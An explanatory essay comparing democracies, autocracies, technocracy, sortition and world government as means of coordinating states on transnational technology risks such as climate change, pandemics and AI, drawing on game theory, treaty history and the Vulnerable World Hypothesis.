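# Which Political and Legal Institutions Can Support Global Coordination on Technology Risks

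## The coordination problem and the institutions compared

A transnational technology risk is a danger that arises from making or using a technology and falls largely on people outside the country responsible. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans for much of the twentieth century, are a clear example. They drift into the stratosphere and break down ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The ozone thins even over countries that never made or used CFCs. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can also harm people far beyond the state that develops them.

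A government can regulate factories and laboratories on its own territory but not those abroad, so reducing global technology risks usually requires agreement between states. Some people think this agreement requires electoral constitutional democracies, whose governments answer to voters and courts. Others put more faith in authoritarian states that can impose burdens without facing an election, in experts, in assemblies chosen by lot, or in a single world authority.

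### Why states acting alone do too little

An intact ozone layer is a global public good. No country can be excluded from its benefits, even if it didn't help pay for them, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) counts a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war among such goods.

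Goods of this sort encourage free riding, enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. Suppose there are a hundred identical countries, and a safety measure costs each country that adopts it 10 but brings every country, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. A country that adopts the measure alone pays 10 and gets 1. If all hundred adopt it, each pays 10 and gets 100. Every government prefers the second outcome, but each is better off by 9 if it does not adopt the measure, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

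Climate policy has produced something close to it. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) recounts that after a conference in Toronto in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but none did. All four were electoral democracies, so elections did not solve the problem there. The problem also extends to small emitters, whose governments could each truthfully say that their own cuts would hardly matter. In 2024, countries that each produced less than 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide together produced 32.8 per cent, according to the Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026).

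Selfishness is only part of the explanation, because a government willing to pay its share may still hold back if it doubts that others will pay theirs. Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* treats this lack of assurance as a separate obstacle. Some states are also large enough to benefit from acting alone. If one country in the example gained 12 from the measure instead of 1, it would adopt the measure whatever the other ninety-nine did.

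### Three kinds of global public good

How much damage free riding does depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for turning the contributions x₁, x₂, … xₙ of a community's members into the amount X that all of them enjoy:

- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions works this way, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from.
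- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, … xₙ). Containing a pathogen comes close, because the country with the poorest controls can reinfect the others.
- Best effort, or best shot: X = max(x₁, … xₙ). Once one laboratory has found a working vaccine, lesser attempts elsewhere add little.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the efficient level under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule, and further short under the best-shot rule. The reason is easiest to see among equal countries. Under the weakest-link rule, the least careful country sets everyone's level of safety, so a country that skimps loses protection itself and cannot free-ride on the others. Under the best-shot rule, one success serves everyone, so each capable country would rather another made the effort, and the one that does make it weighs only its own benefit although the whole world gains.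 Harrison and Hirshleifer tested laboratory subjects under each of the three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found that they behaved as the theory predicts.

The optimistic result for weakest-link problems holds only if all members are willing and able to do their part, and states are often too poor or too torn by war to do so. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) asked players to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for a player who gives too little. The finding is a concern for new technologies because regulators rarely know in advance how much caution is enough.

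The kind of good also determines whether a coalition of like-minded states, such as a club of democracies, can provide it alone. For a good that depends on total effort, such as cutting carbon emissions, the answer depends on the members' share of the total. China produces 32 per cent of fossil carbon dioxide emissions, the United States 13, India 8, the European Union 6 and Japan 2.5, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), from the Australian science agency CSIRO. If the United States, the European Union and Japan stopped burning fossil fuels altogether, nearly four fifths of the emissions would remain. Some of the emissions they cut would probably also move abroad, because fuel-intensive industries gain an advantage wherever no limit applies, an effect Barrett calls trade leakage.

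With a weakest-link good, by contrast, a single country that doesn't take part can undo the work of all the others. Polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, as the Global Polio Eradication Initiative reported in *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* (2026). WHO's table *Global Wild Poliovirus 2018–2026* lists 18 cases of wild polio in the two countries in roughly the first seven months of 2026, but it also lists eight cases in Mozambique in 2022 and detections of the virus in Germany as late as October 2025. No alliance of rich democracies can finish eradication without the Taliban's cooperation. Countries with different types of regime can cooperate on eradication, as the Soviet Union and the United States did when they both backed the campaign that ended smallpox.

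One capable state may be enough to provide a best-effort good. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) cites a missile system to deflect an asteroid and a satellite positioning system, where the builder's own benefit exceeds the cost. A coalition of democracies could fund such a project without other countries' permission, but getting a vaccine to every country after it is developed is often a weakest-link task.

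Many technology risks require states to agree not to build or release something, and Barrett's *Why cooperate?* devotes a chapter to such agreements. They resemble weakest-link goods because one violator may be enough to cause the harm, but only states able to build the technology count as links. The agreement can therefore need few members, but these must include any rivals with the capability, however they govern themselves, which can be very uncomfortable. AI safety probably has elements of every kind of good. Blomquist and colleagues classify shared assessment standards as total effort, basic monitoring wherever developers build or use AI as weakest link, and breakthroughs in methods for verifying that a system is safe as best shot.

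### What an international arrangement has to do

Once a coalition has to include reluctant or hostile states, somebody must set rules, check that members follow them, respond to violations, make joining worthwhile, and revise the rules as science and technology change. These tasks conflict. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and demand deep cuts, and that achieving one or two of these is easy but achieving all three is hard.

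His main example is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped the emissions of industrialised countries. When the United States declined to join, Canada and Japan worried about leakage and insisted on generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb. This credit kept them in the treaty but weakened it. Russia received an allowance well above its actual emissions, in effect an inducement to take part. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and it gave up on meeting it. The caps covered only 2008 to 2012, so negotiators had to start again for any later period.

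Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that the tariffs broke its rules. The WTO could not force the United States to remove them, but it allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU drew up tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due. WTO members thus enforced the ruling themselves, with a penalty aimed at a single offender. A climate treaty has no such penalty built in, because nobody can withhold a stable climate from one country. Some treaties therefore use trade penalties instead, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals did.

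Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Usually a government first signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, formally accepting it as binding. In many countries, ratification requires a vote in parliament. Many treaties enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified. The parties must then perform the treaty in good faith, under a rule of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* quotes. Because states can decline to ratify and parties can often withdraw, enforcement has to cover more than cheating. According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, countries need incentives to ratify a demanding treaty, stay in it and comply with it.

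There is no world police force to supply those incentives. The UN Security Council can order binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* assumes that no international body can enforce agreements on the environment or infectious disease. In lecture slides, Barrett rates the international system very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. By coordination he means cases where each state wants to do what the others are doing, as with a common technical standard. A well-designed treaty is meant to turn an enforcement problem into a coordination problem.

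Governments can also make non-binding agreements, such as declarations, codes of conduct and voluntary standards. These don't need ratification and states break no law by ignoring them, so they are quicker to reach and easier to abandon. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expected AI governance to rely on them at first because conventions are slow to negotiate and ratify. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international bodies that deal with one issue, with none in charge of the rest. It lets states choose a different membership for each task, universal for some and like-minded for others. It also leaves gaps, and a dissatisfied government can move to a friendlier forum or found a new one. AI already has a regime complex, but participation is uneven. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without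 an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none.

### The institutions under comparison

Regime type means the way the rulers of a state gain, keep and lose power. In an electoral constitutional democracy, rulers can lose office in free elections and must obey law that courts enforce. In an autocracy, also called an authoritarian regime here, free elections cannot remove the rulers. Some autocracies are single-party regimes, in which the party can constrain or replace the leader, as the Soviet Communist Party did when it removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Others are personalist regimes, in which nobody can. No institution in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for example, could dismiss him.

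The remaining candidates are mostly proposals, or devices that exist on a small scale:

- Technocracy leaves decisions to appointed experts instead of elected politicians, as many countries do with interest rates.
- Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable, for example through extra votes for those who pass a test.
- Sortition chooses decision-makers from the population by lot, as courts choose juries.
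- A world state would make and enforce law everywhere, and could itself be democratic or despotic.

Several of these institutions can coexist. A democracy or an autocracy can give one question to a panel of experts and another to an assembly chosen by lot.

Which states count as democracies depends on the threshold used. For 2025, the V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, with 74 per cent of the world's people living in the autocracies, as WEXFO reported in *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026). Another 19 per cent live in countries with free elections but badly weakened checks on the government, according to *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), published by the University of Technology Sydney. The remaining 7 per cent live in what V-Dem calls liberal democracies,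 the category closest to full electoral constitutional democracy. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy, as Democracy Without Borders notes, but India holds contested national elections, and a slightly different threshold would reclassify more than a sixth of humanity. Under any of these thresholds, an arrangement open only to democracies would exclude China, the world's largest emitter.

How a state governs its own people is separate from how a group of states makes decisions. Twelve autocracies could found an agency to regulate research on dangerous viruses, give each member one vote and accept majority decisions as binding. The agency's procedure would be democratic, but citizens of the member states could not vote out the people who cast the votes. Conversely, Britain and France are democracies, but either can block a Security Council resolution that every other member supports. Even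 if democracies were proven to keep their treaties better, that would not show how a treaty body should vote. Nor is deadlock in a body that requires unanimity an argument against domestic elections.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a mechanism makes sense, for instance that a leader who faces voters has a reason to keep a public promise, but not how strong that reason is compared with the price of fuel or the fear of a rival. Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect because researchers can assign the rules at random, but volunteers playing for small sums are in a very different position from governments bargaining over weapons. Surveys record what people say they would support before they have had to bear the burdens of the policy.

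Cross-country statistics cover real governments but have a different weakness. Nobody assigns regimes at random, and democracies tend to be richer, which may explain part of what they do differently. The choice of measure matters just as much. Barrett observes that nearly every country had joined the UN climate convention by 2008 and that compliance was perfect, but also that the convention required no emissions cuts. A high compliance score may therefore show only that a treaty requires nothing. It helps to separate policy output (what a government commits to or enacts) from policy outcome (what then changes in the world).

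Records of concealed accidents and outbreaks give direct evidence of whether a government tells its neighbours the truth. But they include only the cover-ups that were discovered, and a free press and independent courts expose more of them, so counting known cover-ups may make the most closed regimes look more honest than they are.

Histories of particular technologies show who blocked an agreement, who paid for it and what changed afterwards, but the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. Anomaly points out that CFCs had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, which could account for much of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties, regardless of the institutions that produced them. AI is the case of most immediate concern and has the shortest record. Most international agreements on AI are recent and non-binding, so they show which governments will sign a text but,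 as yet, little about which would comply with a burdensome one.

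## Theory of why regime type could affect whether states keep agreements

In the example of the hundred countries, each government chooses once, so none has a reason to hold back. Real governments deal with one another year after year, and one that cheats now may lose its partners' cooperation later. Whether this prospect deters cheating depends on how much a government cares about later years, how long the agreement is likely to last and how soon others would notice a violation. Regime type could affect all three factors.

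### A model of cheating and discovery

Suppose two states agree to stop a dangerous line of research. Each year, a state receives a payoff of R = 3 if both comply, T = 5 if it secretly continues the research while the other complies, and P = 1 if both continue. A cheating state gets 5 a year instead of 3 for d years, until its partner finds out and abandons the agreement for good. After that, both get 1 a year.

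Governments usually value later benefits less than immediate ones. A yearly patience of 0.95 means a benefit next year counts for 95 per cent as much as the same benefit today. The agreement may also collapse without cheating, for example if a new government leaves it, and both states then fall back to P again. The discount factor, δ, is patience multiplied by the chance that the agreement survives the year.

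Compliance brings a state R − P more each year than having no agreement, which adds up to (R − P)/(1 − δ) over time. Cheating brings T − P more each year but only for d years, which adds up to (T − P)(1 − δ^d)/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

δ^d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The table takes two states with a patience of 0.95 and varies the rest.

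| Chance the agreement survives each year | δ | Years until discovery (d) | δ^d | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 | Complies |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 3 | 0.44 | Cheats |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 4 | 0.66 | Complies |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 7 | 0.49 | Cheats |

The politically unstable state complies if cheating would be discovered within two years, and the stable state complies if it would be discovered within six. Fast detection can therefore make up for much political instability, but even a very stable government will cheat if nobody is likely to notice for a decade.

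When the condition holds, cooperation can last but is not guaranteed. If each state expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, whatever the value of δ. The model also assumes that a state stops cooperating once its partner cheats. Two rivals might do that, but the members of a climate treaty are unlikely to burn more coal to punish one defector.

Regime type matters in the formula only if it changes one of the terms. People who argue that democracies keep agreements better, or worse, are claiming that elections, courts and a free press do this.

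### Audience costs and openness

The best-known argument that democracies are more likely to keep agreements began as a theory of threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a domestic political penalty for retreating in public, which grows as the confrontation goes on. In the model, relative military strength has no direct effect on who retreats once a crisis has begun. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to retreat, so its rival can take its escalation seriously. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger domestic audiences and so to signal their intentions more credibly.

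Other political scientists extended the idea from threats to promises. As Chiba, Johnson and a co-author describe the argument, citizens who value their state's reputation for keeping commitments are less likely to re-elect a leader who breaks one, so leaders have a reason to keep their commitments.

To add this to the model, suppose a leader suffers a one-off loss A at home when cheating is discovered. The condition for compliance becomes δ^d × [(T − P) + (1 − δ)A] ≥ T − R. When discovery takes seven years, the stable state in the table, which previously cheated, now complies if A is slightly above 1, about half of what a year of compliance is worth to it. If discovery takes fourteen years, A has to exceed 45. Punishment by voters can therefore usefully supplement verification, but it is a very poor substitute.

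Audience costs also depend on voters disapproving when a leader breaks a commitment. In Fearon's model of crises, the public dislikes seeing its leader back down, but voters may welcome leaving a treaty that raises the price of petrol. A candidate who wins office by promising to leave an agreement would face an audience cost for staying in it. Audience costs push leaders to keep promises to their own voters, which may differ from the promises the state made to other countries.

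Openness is probably the more reliable advantage. In a democracy, opposition politicians, journalists and judges can all expose a violation, so a government that wants to cheat has to hide it from all of them. This shortens d, and in the model, cutting d from seven years to four makes the stable state comply even with no audience cost. Openness also reassures partners who would otherwise suspect cheating and start to cheat themselves. But democracies keep military and commercial secrets too, so the advantage is likely to be larger for power stations than for classified weapons programmes. A closed state can also shorten d if it is willing to admit foreign inspectors. The model cannot establish how often each kind of government hides accidents and violations, which is an empirical question.

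### Elections, short horizons and lobbies

Elections can also make promises less reliable. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) accept that alliances between democracies tend to last longer, but dispute that this shows democracies are more dependable when an ally needs them. Their reasons are turnover in office, the short time horizons of elected leaders and the influence of organised interests.

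Elections let voters replace a government's policies, including its foreign commitments, so turnover lowers the chance that an agreement survives. Both states then place less value on the agreement's future benefits. Even a government with stable politics has less reason to comply if it expects the other side to leave after the next election.

A leader's short time horizon matters most when violations take a long time to discover. A president who has three years left in office, and cares only about those years, loses nothing from a violation that will take four years to discover. Political parties weaken this effect, because a party that hopes to win again will suffer from a scandal its last president left behind. Autocrats who expect to rule for life may plan decades ahead, but those who fear a coup may hardly plan beyond the next month, so autocrats are not always more patient than elected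 leaders.

Organised lobbies change the payoffs. The owners and workers of a regulated industry bear large, visible costs, while the benefits of compliance are spread thinly over everyone else, including many people abroad. If campaign money from that industry raises T from 5 to 6, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the stable state complies only if discovery takes at most four years, instead of six. Autocracies also have powerful industries, often run by the ruler's friends or by the state itself, so it isn't obvious whether lobbying weakens compliance more in democracies or in autocracies.

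On balance, theory implies that democracies have a lower d and perhaps a higher A, but not whether their δ is higher or lower. The statistical evidence on alliances is also disputed. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman found that democracies were no more reliable than other regimes once they modelled how states develop.

### Autocrats who answer to elites

Fearon counted rival ministers and politburos among the audiences that can punish a leader, but later scholars tended to assume that autocrats answer to hardly anyone at home. The political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged this assumption in 2008. She argued that leaders face audience costs only if some domestic group can coordinate to remove them and has reason to, disapproves of backing down, and holds power that foreigners can see. Voters are one such group, and a politburo or a military junta can be another.

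Whether officials can remove an authoritarian leader depends on who controls the secret police and appointments. The officials who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 acted only after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not control, and almost all of them kept their posts afterwards. Argentina's junta removed three of its own presidents between 1976 and 1983. Under Saddam Hussein or Kim Il Sung, by contrast, anyone who sounded out a colleague about replacing the leader risked prison or death, and many senior officials were relatives or dependants who would have lost power with him.

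Weeks tested the idea on 1,582 military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring how often the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action. Targets should resist less when they believe a threat. Controlling for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake, she estimated the probability of resistance at about 27 per cent when the challenger was a stable democracy. The probability was about the same for single-party regimes and for monarchies in which the royal family rules together, but higher for military regimes (37 per cent), new democracies (44 per cent) and personalist regimes (48 per cent). Among the autocracies, only personalist regimes and those that had recently undergone upheaval differed clearly from stable democracies.

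These results seriously weaken the simple claim that credibility requires elections. But the measure is indirect, since a target may also stay passive because the threat was trivial. The argument is also harder to extend from threats to treaties when a politburo, rather than an electorate, has to punish the leader. Everyone can see a leader back down in a crisis, but a state that cheats on a treaty does so in secret, and the elites who know about it may be the people running the hidden programme. They have no reason to punish the leader for a violation they approved. They might punish the leader for getting caught, but that deterrent depends on how soon foreigners find out.

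Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, offer a way to accept Weeks's findings without discarding regime type. They argue that every government has a default level of domestic constraint, which is generally higher in democracies. Both autocrats and elected leaders can raise or evade this constraint, but not equally easily, often or safely. The difference between default and voluntary constraint matters to treaty partners because a leader may be able to drop a constraint they took on voluntarily.

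### Hawks and doves

Regime type could also affect whether rivals reach an agreement in the first place, and some autocracies may have an advantage in doing so. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) compares hawks, leaders who favour confrontation, with doves, who favour compromise. Voters know less than their leaders about a rival's intentions, so when a dove proposes a settlement, they can't tell whether the moment is right or the dove would have proposed it anyway. A hawk who proposes the same settlement is more convincing. Elected hawks can therefore win voters' support for a deal, although they seldom want one.

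An autocrat has no voters to convince, so a dovish one can simply act. Goldfien expects this to hold even where party elites can remove the leader, because those elites are well informed and don't need a hawk to reassure them. Elites differ from voters on this point, which limits Weeks's parallel between the two.

Goldfien's evidence comes from two pairs of leaders. Anwar Sadat of Egypt flew to Jerusalem in 1977 while his security forces broke up student protests against the trip, and he kept going when several of his foreign ministers resigned. Menachem Begin, an Israeli hard-liner, could persuade his public that returning the Sinai Peninsula was necessary, and 75 per cent of Israelis supported the Camp David accords just before parliament's vote. Mikhail Gorbachev, a dove, and Ronald Reagan, a hawk, followed the same pattern in negotiating their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

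Both cases ended in success, so they can't show how often autocratic doves fail or how often autocracies produce doves. An autocratic hawk has the same freedom that helped Sadat. Goldfien notes that Israel made peace with King Hussein of Jordan in the 1990s but not with Hafez al-Assad of Syria, and Syrian voters could not replace Assad with someone more flexible.

The theory is also about making peace rather than keeping it. A dove values compliance more than other leaders do, which raises R, but only while the dove is in power. Egypt's treaty with Israel survived Sadat's assassination in 1981, but by then Egypt was recovering the Sinai and receiving substantial American aid, and any successor had reason to protect both.

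### The United States and the Paris Agreement

American membership of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord under which each country sets its own targets, is close to a direct test of the turnover argument. The United States was a member when the agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, according to the timeline kept by Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. Since then the presidency has switched parties three times, and American policy on membership has reversed each time.

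Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, but it could not leave immediately. The exit clause, quoted in full in the United Nations' formal notice of withdrawal, *United States of America* (2025), bars a country from giving notice in its first three years as a party and delays its exit for a year after notice. Trump's administration gave notice on the first possible day, and the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States was back in by 19 February 2021, after about three and a half months outside it. Trump began a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term. The three-year bar had run out, so only the one-year wait remained, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

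The exit clause delayed the first withdrawal for almost an entire presidential term, long enough that an election led to its reversal within weeks. It delayed the second withdrawal by a year.

A rough calculation shows how such a record could affect a demanding agreement. Suppose each election brings a one-in-two chance of a president who leaves the agreement. Spread evenly over four years, that is a yearly survival chance of about 0.84, which gives a δ of 0.80 with a patience of 0.95. Complying is then the better choice only if violations are discovered within three years. The one-in-two chance is an assumption, since two exits in a decade are far too few to estimate it, but foreign governments have to make a similar guess. Biden had promised to cut US emissions to 50 to 52 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030, but the United States was outside the Paris Agreement four years before that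 deadline.

Commitments seem to be most fragile where the main parties disagree about the agreement itself and one official can end it alone. Changes of government alone do not explain the two US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement. Britain, Australia and Brazil all changed governing party between those withdrawals and stayed in. Every other established democracy was also still in the agreement in January 2026, when the only other countries outside it were Iran, Libya and Yemen.

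Neither withdrawal was cheating. The United States gave notice and left by the agreed procedure, so the episode is strong evidence about whether agreements survive but very little about secret violations. The other members did not respond as the injured partner does in the model. The European Commission said in 2018 that the EU would sign no trade agreements with countries that had not ratified Paris, but no other country left the agreement. In *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, written early in the UN climate conference of November 2026, Nevitt (2026) expected observers to judge the meeting largely by who took on the role the United States had left. This response helps the agreement survive, but it also means that a country that leaves faces little penalty.

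### Legislatures and courts as commitment devices

Donald Trump could withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement on his own partly because Barack Obama had joined it through an executive agreement rather than a treaty. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. A president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote, and a successor can end it the same way. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not go through the Senate as a treaty either, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

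Legislative approval could make a promise last longer in two ways. First, it screens out agreements that only one party supports. Second, if the legislature writes the obligations into domestic law, a president who opposes them needs its support to repeal them, and courts can enforce them in the meantime. In the model, suppose a president who wants to leave the agreement takes office with a probability of 0.2 each year, and the legislature agrees to leave half the time. The agreement's yearly chance of survival then rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the state complies even if a violation would take up to four years to discover, instead of two. A legislature that never refuses the ruler adds no such protection, so autocracies mostly cannot use this device, although a strong ruling party may provide some of the same protection.

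The drawback is that fewer agreements are approved. Thirty-four of the hundred US senators can block a treaty, and a requirement that makes it harder for a hostile successor to undo good agreements also makes it harder to revise outdated ones.

Even ratification does not guarantee much if a state needs its legislature's consent to join a treaty but not to leave it. The United States ratified the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, in 1992 with the Senate's consent. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave this treaty too. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records the withdrawal on 27 February 2026, with effect a year later. The exit clause is the same as in the Paris Agreement, so ratification did not make leaving take any longer. The Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties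 but not how it leaves them, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a president who had ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own.

Ratification may even make a withdrawal harder to reverse. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement with a signature, but only parties to the UNFCCC can belong to it, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still cover a return to the UNFCCC. If it doesn't, a future president will need 67 votes in a full Senate. The members of Congress who went to COP31 hoped to rebuild American credibility, according to Truthdig's *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (2026), but they cannot return the United States to either agreement on their own.

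Some democracies limit the executive's power to withdraw from treaties. In October 2016, South Africa's government notified the UN that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. The High Court in Pretoria ruled in February 2017 that the notice was unconstitutional because parliament had not approved it first, and the government revoked the notice the following month.

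## Arguments for authoritarian rule or a world authority, and the replies

Courts and legislatures make it harder for a leader to abandon a promise, but they also make it harder to impose burdens that voters dislike. Since the 1970s some writers have therefore argued that grave environmental or technological dangers call for a government with fewer checks, either within each country or above all of them. They mostly discuss what such a government could do, but to make their case they must also show that it would want to reduce the risk, including the risk to foreigners.

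### Eco-authoritarianism

Eco-authoritarianism is the view that only a government free of democratic constraints can prevent environmental collapse. It took shape after *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, warned that growth in population and industry would run into physical limits. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner reluctantly expected scarcity to require authoritarian government. The political scientist William Ophuls, in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), expected it to require rule by ecological experts. David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith applied the idea to climate change in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007) and proposed rule by a scientifically trained elite. Mark Beeson's *The coming of environmental authoritarianism* (2010) was more a forecast than a proposal, and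 predicted that governments, especially in East and South-East Asia, would restrict freedom as their environments deteriorated.

The argument for authoritarian rule is that people who are free to consume and pollute will together cause a catastrophe. Voters will not accept the limits that would prevent it, according to this argument, but a strong state can impose them anyway.

The claim about free individuals is the free-rider problem again. It holds where nothing restrains them, but democracies regularly restrain polluters. The United States passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and had banned leaded petrol for cars by 1996. An eco-authoritarian can reply that cleaner air benefits the same voters who pay for it, whereas most of the benefit of cutting carbon goes to foreigners and people not yet born. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend heavily on what voters will accept.

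Voters have rejected some limits. Australia's parliament repealed a carbon price in 2014, two years after it took effect, and the French government dropped a rise in fuel tax in 2018 after weeks of protests. But Sweden has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991 and kept the tax through several changes of government. Nobody has shown that voters will reject every adequate policy, as the eco-authoritarian argument requires.

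*Can autocracy handle climate change?* lists centralised policymaking among the advantages that scholars attribute to authoritarian governments. *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change* (Gilley 2012) found that China's approach was better at producing policies than at achieving their goals. The central government could issue ambitious orders quickly, but it relied on local officials to carry them out. In 2010, as the deadline for a five-year energy-saving target approached, some local governments met their quotas by cutting off electricity to homes, and some factories switched to diesel generators.

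China has since centralised its environmental policy further, while adding market mechanisms and controlled public participation. Dan Coby Shahar's *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015) helps to explain why an authoritarian government would want that participation. A ruling elite administers badly if it ignores its citizens, but if it consults them, it has to accommodate the preferences it was supposed to override. Shahar observes that authoritarian governments have increasingly chosen to include citizens, which undermines the case for authoritarian government.

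Coercion sometimes achieves an environmental goal. In *Authoritarian Environmentalism*, an exchange in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Human Rights Watch researcher Yaqiu Wang (2022) calls abandoning human rights for the sake of the climate "fundamentally ineffective". China's forestry reforms are some evidence against that claim, because they curbed environmental damage and spurred large-scale reforestation, though they also left many rural people without work or enough fuel. Another contributor to the exchange is more cautious and considers both the results and the downsides of China's green policies hard to establish.

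A government that can impose limits can also remove them. Egypt's government began creating nature reserves in the Sinai in the early 1980s, and observers credited Hosni Mubarak's centralised rule for how quickly it did so. In the early 2000s the same government removed protections to make room for tourism. Shearman and Smith hope to avoid such reversals by giving power to people who understand ecology, but somebody has to select these people and later replace them. Shahar doubts that any society could keep such an elite capable and benevolent over generations.

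Even a competent ruler who wants to protect their own country's environment may free-ride on other countries' efforts. Total control over citizens does not change that incentive. Eco-authoritarianism could solve a global problem only if the rulers of the main polluting countries cared about foreigners, or if one ruler governed the places that produce most of the pollution.

The political theorist Ross Mittiga defends a narrower position, that a climate emergency might make some authoritarian measures legitimate. Such measures must be necessary, likely to succeed and proportionate, and he thinks forced abortions and sterilisations could never meet these conditions. His position is closer to the emergency powers in many democratic constitutions than to a case for autocracy. *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency* objects that leaders cannot ensure survival without the necessary information.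 If autocracies suppress bad news, as critics argue, their measures will often fail Mittiga's test of likely success.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if making them had taken only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, instead of kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The method would eventually have leaked, and no government could have collected all the glass.

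The hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

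- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

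Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could exploit this condition, and they call for different remedies.

| Vulnerability | How the harm arises | Bostrom's illustration | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear weapons | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that escapes retaliation | Global governance |
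| Type-2b | Many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act | Much worse global warming | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| Type-0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by the first developer and by those who follow |

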